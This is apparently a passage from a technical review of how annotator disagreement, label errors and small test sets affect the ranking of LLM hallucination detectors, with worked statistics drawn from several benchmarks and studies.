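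The financial figures are the most informative, because they come from 200 judgements at each level on the same 50 samples. The annotators disagreed on implied claims in 50 cases, mainly when a model had faithfully repeated a phrase such as "remained stable" and they weren't sure whether that counted as grounded. The three FaithBench figures all come from the same annotations, so they show how much depends on borderline labels. The discussion round probably also raised these figures, which makes them hard to compare with the independent labels of Valjakka and colleagues.

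The two TRIVIA+ percentages suggest that majority votes are less reliable than they would be if annotators made mistakes independently. With independent mistakes and only two labels, a label that two annotators agreed on would be right in $0.77^2/(0.77^2+0.23^2)$, or 92%, of cases. TRIVIA+ has four labels, so two annotators who were both wrong should pick the same label less often, and the figure should be even higher. The actual figure is 89%, which suggests that annotators tend to make the same mistakes, probably because a detail buried in a long article is hard for everyone to find.

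For the first third of TRIVIA+, two people labelled each sentence, and others joined in only if those two disagreed, so the extra votes could never correct a mistake that the first two shared. For the rest, three people labelled each item, after the designers had removed several weak annotators using the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement. The model works well against carelessness, but if most annotators misread an instruction in the same way, it will give the highest error rates to the few who read it correctly.

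### Agreement on the wrong rule

High agreement shows that annotators applied some rule consistently, but not that they applied the rule in the paper or the one a reader wants. The annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* reached near-perfect kappa, but they agreed that hedged errors are not hallucinations, so the high kappa doesn't make their labels suitable for someone who needs to catch every factual error.

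Annotators can also drift from the stated rule without anyone noticing. Under a strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people who give a summary a single label instead accept it if most of it is right. To test this, they had five language models judge each sentence, then combined the verdicts using both the minimum, which implements the strict rule, and the mean, which gives partial credit.

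On the 644 summaries in AggreFact-Other, the human labels correlated slightly better with the mean for all five models (0.24 against 0.19 for the largest model). On two other datasets, the mean did better for three of the five, mostly by margins smaller than the uncertainty. The clearest statistical result came from HaluEval's 20,000 summaries, but it isn't evidence about annotators, because no person assigned those labels.

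A manual check provides better evidence. In AggreFact-Other, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. A reviewer checked 28 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 22 were unfaithful. In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the models flagged only 2% of the summaries labelled faithful, so missed errors may be a serious problem in one dataset and negligible in another.

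Kappa cannot reveal this bias, because annotators who all let the same small error pass in a long summary agree perfectly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector averaging over sentences can then rank above one that follows the published definition more strictly.

### A benchmark for borderline cases

Ding and colleagues built VeriGray, a benchmark that gives borderline sentences their own labels instead of forcing them into "faithful" or "unfaithful". It contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Some of the summaries come from FaithBench, and newer models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. Two graduate students with publications on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences. In the definitions, $D$ is the source document, $E$ is outside knowledge that does not conflict with it, $s$ is the sentence, and $\models$ means "implies".

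| Class | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | $D\models s$, and $D$ states every event and relation in $s$ | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | $D\models s$, but not explicitly | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | $D\not\models s$, but $D\cup E\models s$ | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of $s$ or $D$ lead to different classes | under 1% |
| Fabricated | $D\cup E\not\models s$, and $D$ does not contradict $s$ | 12% |
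| Contradicting | $D\models\neg s$ | about 3% |
| No-Fact | Nothing to check | the rest |

An Out-Dependent sentence takes outside knowledge to verify. In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and later collected his sixth, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Someone who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket will call this supported, while others may call it invented. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent label, so the label doesn't depend on what they happened to know. The "Fabricated" label covers additions that nobody could verify as well as false ones.

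Outside knowledge was a much more common source of doubt than ambiguous wording. The doubtful cases also matter more for better generators. In GPT-5's summaries, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Its rate of unfaithful sentences could therefore be 6% or 22%, depending on whether a benchmark counts those two classes as unfaithful.

The definitions don't remove all judgement. Ding and colleagues list cases in which they think FaithBench's annotators were wrong, including two where the annotators were unanimous. In one of those two, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. Ding and colleagues label this Ambiguous, but the natural reading is that Turkey meant its own airspace, so the annotators' verdict of a clear error looks right.

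They scored 15 detectors in two ways. The first drops the Out-Dependent, Ambiguous and No-Fact sentences and computes balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences. The second drops only No-Fact and ranks the other classes by degree, in the order of the table. Its ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(x_i,x_j)\in\mathcal{P}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)<f(x_j)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=f(x_j)]\Big)$$

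where $\mathcal{P}$ contains every pair in which $x_i$ has a more faithful label than $x_j$, and $f$ is the detector's verdict, 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. With only two classes of label, $1-L_{\text{rank}}$ would equal balanced accuracy, so the table shows it in that form.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, borderline cases dropped | Rank | $1-L_{\text{rank}}$, borderline cases kept | Rank |
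|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 1 | 68.1% | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 2 | 67.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 3 | 66.6% | 3 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 8 | 56.8% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 9 | 55.7% | 11 |
| ReDeEP | 57.1% | 11 | 56.7% | 9 |
| ANAH-v2 | 53.3% | 14 | 53.2% | 12 |

Scores fell, but the order hardly changed. The top eight detectors kept their places, and rho between the two full rankings is 0.97. Part of the fall comes from the metric, because a yes-or-no verdict cannot rank six classes. Given the rounded shares above, a detector that perfectly separated supported sentences from all others would score only about 83%.

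GPT-5's lead deserves some suspicion. The model was one of five whose disagreement with a label sent that label back for review, so some of its verdicts may have influenced the final labels. The version with retrieval also searched the web pages that annotators had saved as evidence for the Out-Dependent class.

Counting the borderline classes as either faithful or unfaithful would affect some detectors more than others. GPT-5 with retrieval caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences, but when it misclassified Out-Dependent sentences, it usually labeled them faithful. If it flagged a third of the Out-Dependent sentences, counting them as unfaithful would lower its recall to about 58%. A stricter detector that accepts only what the document implies would lose less recall. Counting Out-Dependent sentences as faithful would instead penalize the stricter detector for flagging them.

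*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found a less stable ranking. The study searched 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks for doubtful labels. People reviewed 344 of the examples and judged 159 ambiguous (9.1% of the collection) and 117 mislabelled. The researchers then removed the ambiguous examples, corrected the mislabelled ones and compared nine detectors again. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, and rho between the two rankings is 0.90. The four detectors that changed places had started within four points of each other, so a small change in the data was enough to reorder them.

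On the ambiguous examples alone, MiniCheck came first with an F1 (averaged over the two classes) of 30.9, while OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4. Seo and colleagues suspect this is because benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently, but the way they chose examples for review is probably a bigger cause. An example reached the human reviewers only if at least one of four large language models disagreed with its original label and gave reasons that three LLM judges accepted. Models that resemble those four were therefore bound to score badly against the original labels. The same selection may have hurt MiniCheck in the cleaned ranking, since the corrections could only move labels towards verdicts that large models had given. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the comparison, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

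### Where an error begins and ends

Annotators who find the same error in a sentence may still mark different words. If a bridge opened in 1978 and an answer says it "opened in 1987", one person may mark only "1987" and another all three words.

Belikova and Rykov measured such differences in Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual dataset that keeps every annotator's marks. Its English test set has 154 outputs with about 11 sets of marks each. They compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations in which both people had marked something. In 22.3% of these pairs, one person's marks lay inside the other's, and both had marked the same number of separate stretches of text. The two annotators in such a pair disagree about the extent of an error but probably not about its existence.

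To see what this does to scores, they treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that person's marks against everyone else's. They combined the others' marks either by majority, which gives a narrow reference, or by union, which includes every character that anyone marked. Exact span F1 gives credit only for identical boundaries. Character F1 and intersection over union (IoU) measure how many characters the two sets share. Belikova and Rykov added a fourth metric, Span Coverage F1, which accepts any mark that lies inside a reference mark. For predicted spans $P$ and reference spans $G$,

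$$P_{\text{cov}}=\frac{|\{p\in P:\exists g\in G,\ p\subseteq g\}|}{|P|},\qquad R_{\text{cov}}=\frac{|\{g\in G:\exists p\in P,\ p\subseteq g\}|}{|G|}$$

and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. In the bridge example, a detector that marks "1987" scores 1 if the reference is "opened in 1987". If the detector and the reference swap marks, it scores 0. IoU is 0.29 in both cases, because four of the 14 characters are shared.

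| Metric | Held-out annotator against majority | Held-out annotator against union | One character marked in each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Against the union, the same human marks have average scores from 0.071 to 0.750. A detector with an exact span F1 of 0.3 would do about as well as a person does against the majority of the other annotators, though the score may look poor. The last column shows the weakness of Span Coverage F1, which gives a perfect score to a detector that marks a single character inside each error. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting it together with an overlap metric such as IoU.

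These choices favour different detectors. A detector that marks single wrong words will do well on Span Coverage F1, especially against a union of the annotators' marks. One that marks whole clauses will do better on IoU if the reference marks are long. A reader who wants to highlight suspicious passages for an editor can probably ignore small boundary differences. Exact boundaries matter more if a program will delete the marked text.

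### Settling disagreement or keeping it

Most benchmarks combine several people's labels into one, and how they do so is part of the label rule. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two summary datasets that do this differently. SummEval counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top score, so one dissenting expert is enough to fail it. QAGS-C accepts a sentence if two of three experts accept it, and a summary passes if all its sentences do.

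Settling disagreements is most justified when an annotator has missed an error. If only one of three annotators notices a wrong date, the date is still wrong. A majority vote would mislabel it, and a label of "one-third hallucinated" would measure only how hard the error was to spot. Adjudication, in which people recheck disputed items against the evidence, can correct the mistake, and it produces the yes-or-no labels that a filter needs.

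Adjudication can also bring in new biases, as the same study shows. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the summaries, and two people then reviewed cases in which the models and the dataset label were not unanimous. When both models disagreed with the dataset, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. The accuracy of both models rose:

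| Dataset | GPT-5 Mini, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C | 86.0%, 90.2% | 87.7%, 96.2% | 1.7 points, 6.0 points |
| SummEval | 88.7%, 91.0% | 86.9%, 90.7% | 1.8 points, 0.3 points |

The same procedure more than tripled the gap on one dataset and almost closed it on the other, without changing which model led. The SummEval figures are partly extrapolated from 100 of the 242 disputed cases. More seriously, the adjudicators could see the models' explanations while deciding, and they used their own ideas of what a hallucination is. If they couldn't agree, a five-way vote decided, and two of the votes came from the models being tested. Nobody reviewed the cases in which both models agreed with the dataset, so errors common to all three remained. The study shows that the original labels are disputable, but the new ones aren't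 clearly better.

Keeping the distribution of labels makes more sense when a text has several reasonable readings or a boundary is vague. A detector can then get credit for giving a doubtful case an intermediate score. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* by correlating a detector's probability for each character with the share of annotators who marked it. They also report IoU, which counts a character as marked if at least one annotator marked it. A majority rule would have discarded around four fifths of the marked characters, because most had only one mark.

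The two metrics agreed closely across the competing systems, and the same teams led on both in each language, so the choice between keeping shares and taking the union mattered little there. But neither metric shows what would happen under a majority vote, and the contest covers descriptions of images.

Label distributions need many annotators. If a third of all readers would call an output hallucinated, three annotators will all call it sound about 30% of the time. A distribution also mixes missed errors with real differences of opinion unless the annotators explain their labels.

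The choice can reverse a ranking, as this invented example shows. Three annotators label outputs A, B, C and D. All three call A hallucinated, two call B hallucinated, one calls C hallucinated, and none call D hallucinated. From highest score to lowest, Detector X ranks the outputs A, C, B, D, and Detector Y ranks them B, A, D, C.

| Treatment of the votes | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
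| Majority vote (AUROC) | 0.75 | 1 |
| One vote is enough (AUROC) | 1 | 0.67 |
| All three votes needed (AUROC) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Split cases dropped (AUROC) | 1 | 1 |
| Outputs ranked by number of votes (rho) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Detector Y ranks first under a majority vote, while X ranks first under three of the other ways of handling disagreement. Dropping the split cases hides the difference between them. If a dataset includes every annotator's labels, a reader can run this comparison on real detectors. If the leader changes, the reader needs to examine the disputed outputs to find out why annotators disagreed. When some annotators missed errors, people who haven't seen any detector's verdict should adjudicate. If the instructions had gaps, they need a new rule, and the outputs need to be labeled again. Outputs that are still disputed after that are best scored as a separate group.

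## Estimating how label errors and small samples affect a ranking

Careful adjudication still leaves some wrong labels in a test set, and the test set is only a sample of the outputs a detector will be run on. Either problem can change which detector ranks first. The effect of wrong labels depends on how many there are and, above all, on whether they are related to the detectors' scores.

### Random label errors

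Let $A$ be a detector's true AUROC. Let $a$ be the share of sound outputs among those labelled hallucinated, and $b$ the share of hallucinated outputs among those labelled sound. We assume that the label errors are random, meaning that among outputs that really are hallucinated, the detector's scores have the same distribution whether the label is right or wrong, and the same is true among sound outputs.

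AUROC on the faulty labels compares a random output labelled hallucinated with a random output labelled sound. There are four kinds of pair:

| Output labelled hallucinated is really | Output labelled sound is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinated | sound | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| hallucinated | hallucinated | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5 |
| sound | sound | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5 |
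| sound | hallucinated | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\text{observed AUROC}=0.5+(1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved the same result in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), while studying how to train classifiers on faulty labels.

Suppose a test has 2,000 outputs, of which 700 (35%) are hallucinated, and a random 15% of the labels are flipped. Then 105 hallucinated outputs are labelled "sound" and 195 sound outputs are labelled "hallucinated". Of the 790 outputs labelled hallucinated, 195 are sound, so $a$ is 0.247. Of the 1,210 labelled sound, 105 are hallucinated, so $b$ is 0.087. The factor $1-a-b$ is about 0.67, so a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as about 0.70.

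The same factor applies to every detector, so the expected order stays the same unless $a+b$ exceeds 1, which would mean the labels are worse than guessing. But a lead of 0.05 shrinks to 0.033 while the sampling error stays about the same, so detecting the lead takes roughly 2.25 times as many outputs. Random label errors can therefore still change the order in a small test. *MCQA-Eval* (2025), a paper on evaluating confidence measures, added noise to correctness labels and found that the ranking of the measures became unstable as the noise increased.

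How much AUROC falls depends on the share of outputs that are hallucinated as well as on the flip rate. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula in which the factor is $1-2p$ for a flip rate of $p$, but it holds only when half the outputs are hallucinated. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 5% of GPT-4's answers are hallucinated. At that share, flipping 15% of the labels means that 77% of the outputs labelled hallucinated are really sound. The factor is then 0.22, which reduces an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.57, whereas the simpler formula gives 0.71.

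A human check of a random sample of the labels gives estimates of both $a$ and $b$, which can be very unequal. When Seo and colleagues corrected their collection of fact-checking examples, the number of supported examples from one source, AggreFact-CNN, rose from 47 to 62, even though they removed 12 ambiguous examples. So at least 15 of the 47 examples originally labelled unsupported were actually supported, and $a$ is at least 0.32. With labels like that, a perfect detector would score at most 0.84 if the errors were random. Seo and colleagues warn that their error rates don't apply to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples first.

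### Why F1 has no such guarantee

F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of the number of flagged outputs and the number labelled hallucinated. Randomly flipped labels make some correct flags look wrong and some wrong flags look correct. The second effect helps a detector more if it flags many outputs that contain no hallucination. The table shows two invented detectors on the 2,000 outputs described above.

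| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 400 | 1,000 |
| Of these, really hallucinated | 380 | 570 |
| Of these, labelled hallucinated after the flips | 326 | 549 |
| F1 on true labels | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| F1 after the flips | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Balanced accuracy on true labels | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy after the flips | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Detector X leads on F1 with the true labels but trails clearly after the flips, even though the errors are random. The F1 of a detector that flagged every output would rise from 0.52 to 0.57. Tuning thresholds on faulty labels makes this worse, because the threshold with the highest F1 then tends to flag too many outputs.

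Balanced accuracy keeps the two detectors in order because it follows the same formula as AUROC. Menon and colleagues show that, apart from rescaling, it is the only weighted sum of the two error rates that does so for every kind of random corruption they consider. It is therefore better than F1 for comparing detectors that give only yes-or-no verdicts when the labels are known to contain errors. Plain accuracy also keeps the detectors in order if both classes have the same flip rate $p$, since a true accuracy of $A$ then becomes $p+(1-2p)A$.

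### Errors that the labeller and a detector share

The formula fails if the labeller tends to mislabel outputs that a detector scores unusually high or low. Suppose a test has 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers, and the labeller wrongly marks the 20 longest sound answers as hallucinated. A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.79 on the faulty labels, as the formula predicts.

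A second detector gives long answers high scores. It ranks a hallucinated answer above one of the 80 shorter sound answers 90% of the time, but above one of the 20 long ones only 40% of the time, so its true AUROC is 0.80. With the faulty labels, its high scores for those 20 long answers count as successes. If it ranks them above the shorter sound answers 94% of the time, its measured AUROC rises to 0.91, and the worse detector leads by 0.12. A larger test with the same kind of errors would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

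Santilli and colleagues derive a general rule that AUROC is too high if answers are more likely to be mislabeled as correct when the detector is confident, and too low in the opposite case. Length is their main example, but they suggest that unusual words could have the same effect. An answer with rare words may get a high uncertainty score because the generator assigns them low probability, and a label rule based on word overlap may mark it incorrect because the reference uses more common ones.

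Anyone with a human-checked sample can test whether the label errors are random for a given detector. They can take the outputs that people judged sound and compare the detector's scores for those the automatic rule labelled hallucinated with its scores for the rest, then do the same for the outputs that people judged hallucinated. If the scores differ within either group, the errors aren't random for that detector, and the formula can't correct its AUROC.

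The risk is greatest when the same process labels a detector's training and test data. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled these entities in both the training and test texts. To check the labels, the team inserted 904 known errors into Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

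If labels had random errors at those rates, even a perfect detector could not score above about 0.82, whatever the share of hallucinated entities. Yet on long answers to factual questions, the best probes reached 0.89 with one generator and 0.90 with another. This may be because Claude labels ordinary model output more accurately than passages with inserted errors, or because the probes learned some of Claude's mistakes. For example, Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated if the search found insufficient information about it, so a probe could score well by flagging real but obscure people. When they compared Claude's labels with one person's, 84% matched, but they compared only 50 entities, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

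Shared errors probably don't explain the probes' whole advantage, because the best probes also beat semantic entropy on mathematics problems, which contain no entities for Claude to label. Their leads there are 0.03 and 0.08, compared with 0.17 and 0.19 on the long answers. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to show how much of the lead on long answers comes from the labels.

### Four kinds of label error on TRIVIA+

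*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (May 2026) tests the effect of label errors on real detectors. It releases four faulty sets of labels for TRIVIA+, alongside the labels that come from several annotators' votes:

- LLM labels come from a commercial language model that judged each answer against its article.
- Dissenting-worker labels take an annotator at random and use that person's label wherever it differs from the final one. If one annotator doesn't produce enough errors, others follow.
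- Dissenting-label errors replace randomly chosen final labels with a label from an annotator who disagreed.
- Random flips reverse labels without regard to content.

The detectors were SelfCheckGPT running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three LLM judges based on the same model, and a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. The first judge used a plain prompt, the second added three examples that it had previously got wrong (a few-shot prompt), and the third used a version of that few-shot prompt rewritten by an optimization tool. The scores are F1.

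| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Plain judge | Few-shot judge | Optimized judge | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| LLM | 0.763 | not scored | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting label | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

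The few-shot judge has an F1 of 0.929 on the LLM labels and 0.692 on the clean ones. The LLM labels are almost certainly the plain judge's own verdicts, since both come from the same prompt and have the same accuracy, 74.9%. That would also explain why the plain judge has no score in this row. The few-shot judge is the same model with three examples added to the prompt, so its high score mainly shows that the examples rarely changed its verdicts. If the errors in the LLM labels had been random, its F1 on them would have been about 0.62, based on the plain judge's precision and recall on the clean labels.

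The effect on the ranking is large. The optimized judge is 0.005 behind SelfCheckGPT on clean labels but 0.149 ahead on LLM labels. SelfCheckGPT also gains from the LLM labels, probably because it uses Claude too. Even the fine-tuned model, which is unrelated to Claude, agrees with the LLM labels in 68.5% of cases, compared with about 62% expected if the label errors were random. Some answers are probably difficult for any detector, so using a different model as the labeller reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

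The paper describes all four noise levels as 15%, but the LLM labels are 74.9% accurate, so 25.1% of them are wrong. The LLM row therefore differs from the others in both the number and kind of errors, and comparing rows can't separate the two effects. The extra errors alone can't explain the jump to 0.929, because more random errors would have lowered the few-shot judge's score.

The dissenting-worker labels barely changed any score. TRIVIA+ suggests that human errors fall mostly on difficult answers, where the detectors are also often wrong, so the gains and losses cancel out. It describes the results for dissenting labels as similar, but those scores fell by 0.03 to 0.06. The two schemes use the same annotators' disagreements and differ mainly in whether the errors come from a few people or from everyone, so this difference may matter more than the explanation implies.

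Under random flips, the fine-tuned model moves from last place to first, but all five scores lie between 0.607 and 0.620. With 645 test answers, each score has a margin of error of almost ±0.05, so this order means very little.

The way the paper sets thresholds probably explains the change. The judges give yes-or-no verdicts, while for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model, the paper chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the test set. If it did so again for each set of labels, these two detectors could adapt to the flips by flagging more answers. Their accuracy supports this. Random flips of 15% should change an accuracy of $q$ to $0.15+0.7q$:

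| Detector | Accuracy on clean labels | Predicted after random flips | Reported after random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 0.749 | 0.674 | 0.664 |
| Few-shot judge | 0.738 | 0.667 | 0.656 |
| Optimized judge | 0.718 | 0.653 | 0.648 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.757 | 0.680 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.727 | 0.659 | 0.605 |

The predictions are close for the three judges but much too high for the two detectors with adjustable thresholds. With the threshold from the clean labels, the fine-tuned model's expected F1 after the flips would be about 0.60, below the scores reported for the other four detectors.

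Errors in training labels are a separate problem because they change the detector itself, not just its measured score. The fine-tuned model's F1 on clean test labels was between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on which faulty set it was trained on, compared with 0.663 after training on clean labels. The few-shot judge stayed between 0.685 and 0.692, which is unsurprising because it sees only three labelled examples. The optimized judge scored between 0.656 and 0.675, sometimes higher than with clean examples.

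The fine-tuned model's drop is small for a test of this size, though it appeared with all four faulty sets. The LLM labels, which have the most errors, caused the smallest drop. The paper's introduction identifies non-random errors as the harmful kind, but its discussion of these results reports no significant difference between random and non-random errors in training.

### A reversed ranking based on 17 correct answers

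Sampling error can reorder detectors even when every label is right. For example, Mittal and Mittal gave each of two small models 200 TriviaQA questions and compared semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, a score based on token probabilities, and a simple measure of word overlap between the answer and five further samples. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Detector | AUROC, Llama-3.2-3B | Rank | AUROC, Qwen2.5-3B | Rank |
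|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.836 [0.746, 0.908] | 1 | 0.873 [0.767, 0.965] | 3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 [0.543, 0.883] | 2 | 0.856 [0.720, 0.960] | 4 |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 [0.573, 0.838] | 3 | 0.887 [0.815, 0.946] | 2 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 [0.499, 0.859] | 4 | 0.892 [0.798, 0.964] | 1 |

Spearman's rho between the two rankings is −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts" between the models. But there are only 24 ways to rank four detectors. One of these is a complete reversal, with a rho of −1, and three others have a rho of −0.80. Two unrelated rankings would therefore have a rho of −0.80 or lower by chance one time in six, and would be completely reversed one time in 24.

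The rankings are also unreliable. According to the labels, Llama answered 12 questions correctly and Qwen only five. Each of Qwen's correct answers therefore determines a fifth of every AUROC in Qwen's column, where first and last place differ by 0.036. If a detector's score for one correct answer rose past its scores for 35 of the 195 wrong ones, its AUROC would fall by that amount.

Adding questions would narrow the intervals slowly, because their width shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of outputs in the rarer class. The interval for semantic entropy on Llama is 0.36 wide. Reducing it to 0.09 would take about 16 times as many correct answers, or 3,200 questions at the same accuracy. Choosing easier questions would reduce the number needed by making the two classes closer in size, but this is suitable only if the detector will face similar questions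 in use.

Mittal and Mittal acknowledge the small number of correct answers and present the result as one counterexample to the idea that rankings transfer between models. The data cannot support even one counterexample, because they are consistent with a real reversal, the same order on both models, or four detectors that are about equally good.

### Comparing two detectors with a paired bootstrap

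Mittal and Mittal also describe the word-overlap measure as statistically indistinguishable from the two sampling methods, because their confidence intervals overlap. That test is too crude because all the detectors score the same answers. A sample with unusually difficult answers will tend to lower all their scores together. This shared variation widens each detector's interval, but most of it cancels out in the difference between two detectors.

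A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of that difference:

1. Make a table with one row per output, containing its label and the scores from both detectors.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all. Keep each row intact. If one class is rare, draw from the two classes separately so that their sizes stay fixed.
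3. Compute both AUROCs on the drawn rows and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. If it contains 0, the test has not shown which detector is better.

Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.03. Their separate intervals, 0.74 to 0.86 and 0.69 to 0.81, overlap. But if the sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is $0.03\sqrt{2(1-0.8)}$, or 0.019, and the interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. The first detector is then better, at least on outputs and labels like these. If the errors were uncorrelated, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.13, and we couldn't tell which detector was better.

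Word overlap beats semantic entropy by 0.145 on Llama and trails it by 0.019 on Qwen. Treating the published intervals as independent gives a range of about −0.05 to 0.34 for the difference on Llama. A paired interval could well be narrower, since both detectors use the same five samples. Testing whether the order really changes between models requires another interval, for the 0.164 change in the difference. Anyone can compute both intervals, because Mittal and Mittal have released the score for every answer. But even a bootstrap is unreliable with so few correct answers, since it can only resample the same five or 12.

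The rows must also be independent. In TRIVIA+, up to three models answered the same question from the same article, so their answers may be difficult for the same reason. Drawing whole questions, with all their answers, avoids treating those answers as independent evidence.

This interval accounts only for which outputs happened to be in the test set. It doesn't account for errors that the labeller shares with one detector, and it treats the labels as fixed even if an LLM judge would give different ones on a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that relying on a single judge can give a detector's measured AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is larger than many published gaps between detectors. Using the labels of one judge, chosen at random from several, for each draw would include that variation in the interval.

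The same procedure works for a whole ranking if we compute every detector's AUROC on each set of drawn rows and count how often each detector comes first. If the published leader comes first in 55% of the draws and a much cheaper detector does in 40%, the test gives little reason to pay for the leader.

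## Testing detectors on each kind of error separately

Two published rankings that define hallucination differently usually also differ in the generator, the questions and the detectors' settings, so a reader can't tell which difference changed the order. A better test varies only the kind of error that counts and keeps everything else fixed. Janiak and colleagues came close to this when they ranked the same detectors under two labeling rules, but both rules were meant to measure correctness. The studies in this section divide the errors into kinds.

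If every kind of error faces the same sound outputs, a detector's overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}=\sum_k w_k A_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of hallucinated outputs that are of kind $k$, and $A_k$ is the chance that an output of that kind scores above a sound one. Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on the first kind of error and 0.50 on the second, while another has 0.75 on both. The first detector has the higher overall AUROC only if more than 62.5% of the errors are of the first kind. Two careful tests can therefore rank the detectors differently just because they contain the two kinds of error in different proportions.

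### Confabulations, semantic illusions and expressed uncertainty

Kim and colleagues tested existing detection methods on three classes of questions that the models answered wrongly: semantic illusions, which at least one rephrasing corrects; confabulations, which no rephrasing corrects; and expressed uncertainty, where no rephrasing corrects the answer but the model admits doubt at least once. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without source documents, and generated answers with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. About ten paraphrases were enough for the labels to agree with those from the full set at a kappa of roughly 0.8. Adding paraphrases can only turn confabulations into semantic illusions, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

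They labelled the questions under two schemes. In the first, they instructed the model only to answer, and in the second, they also invited it to say "I don't know". The table shows average results for the seven methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions: share of missed questions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
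| Mean hallucination score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors not detected | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| With the invitation: share of missed questions | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Mean hallucination score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors not detected | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The study covers 14 methods, but several are not detectors in the usual sense. ActLCD changes how a model selects each word, DRAG supplies outside knowledge, and SECA rewrites questions to provoke hallucinations. Kim and colleagues also report averages for groups of methods instead of individual results, so readers cannot compute a rank correlation from the paper.

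The ranking of the uncertainty-based groups changes with the kind of error. Methods that infer doubt from the model's wording are the best group at detecting expressed uncertainty and the worst at detecting confabulations, where methods that use internal states do best. But the wording group has only two members, and one of them, UQ Heads, also belongs to the internal-states group. The ranking doesn't change when methods are grouped by what they assume about the model's knowledge. Methods that assume the model has the relevant knowledge detect all three classes better than methods that assume it lacks that knowledge.

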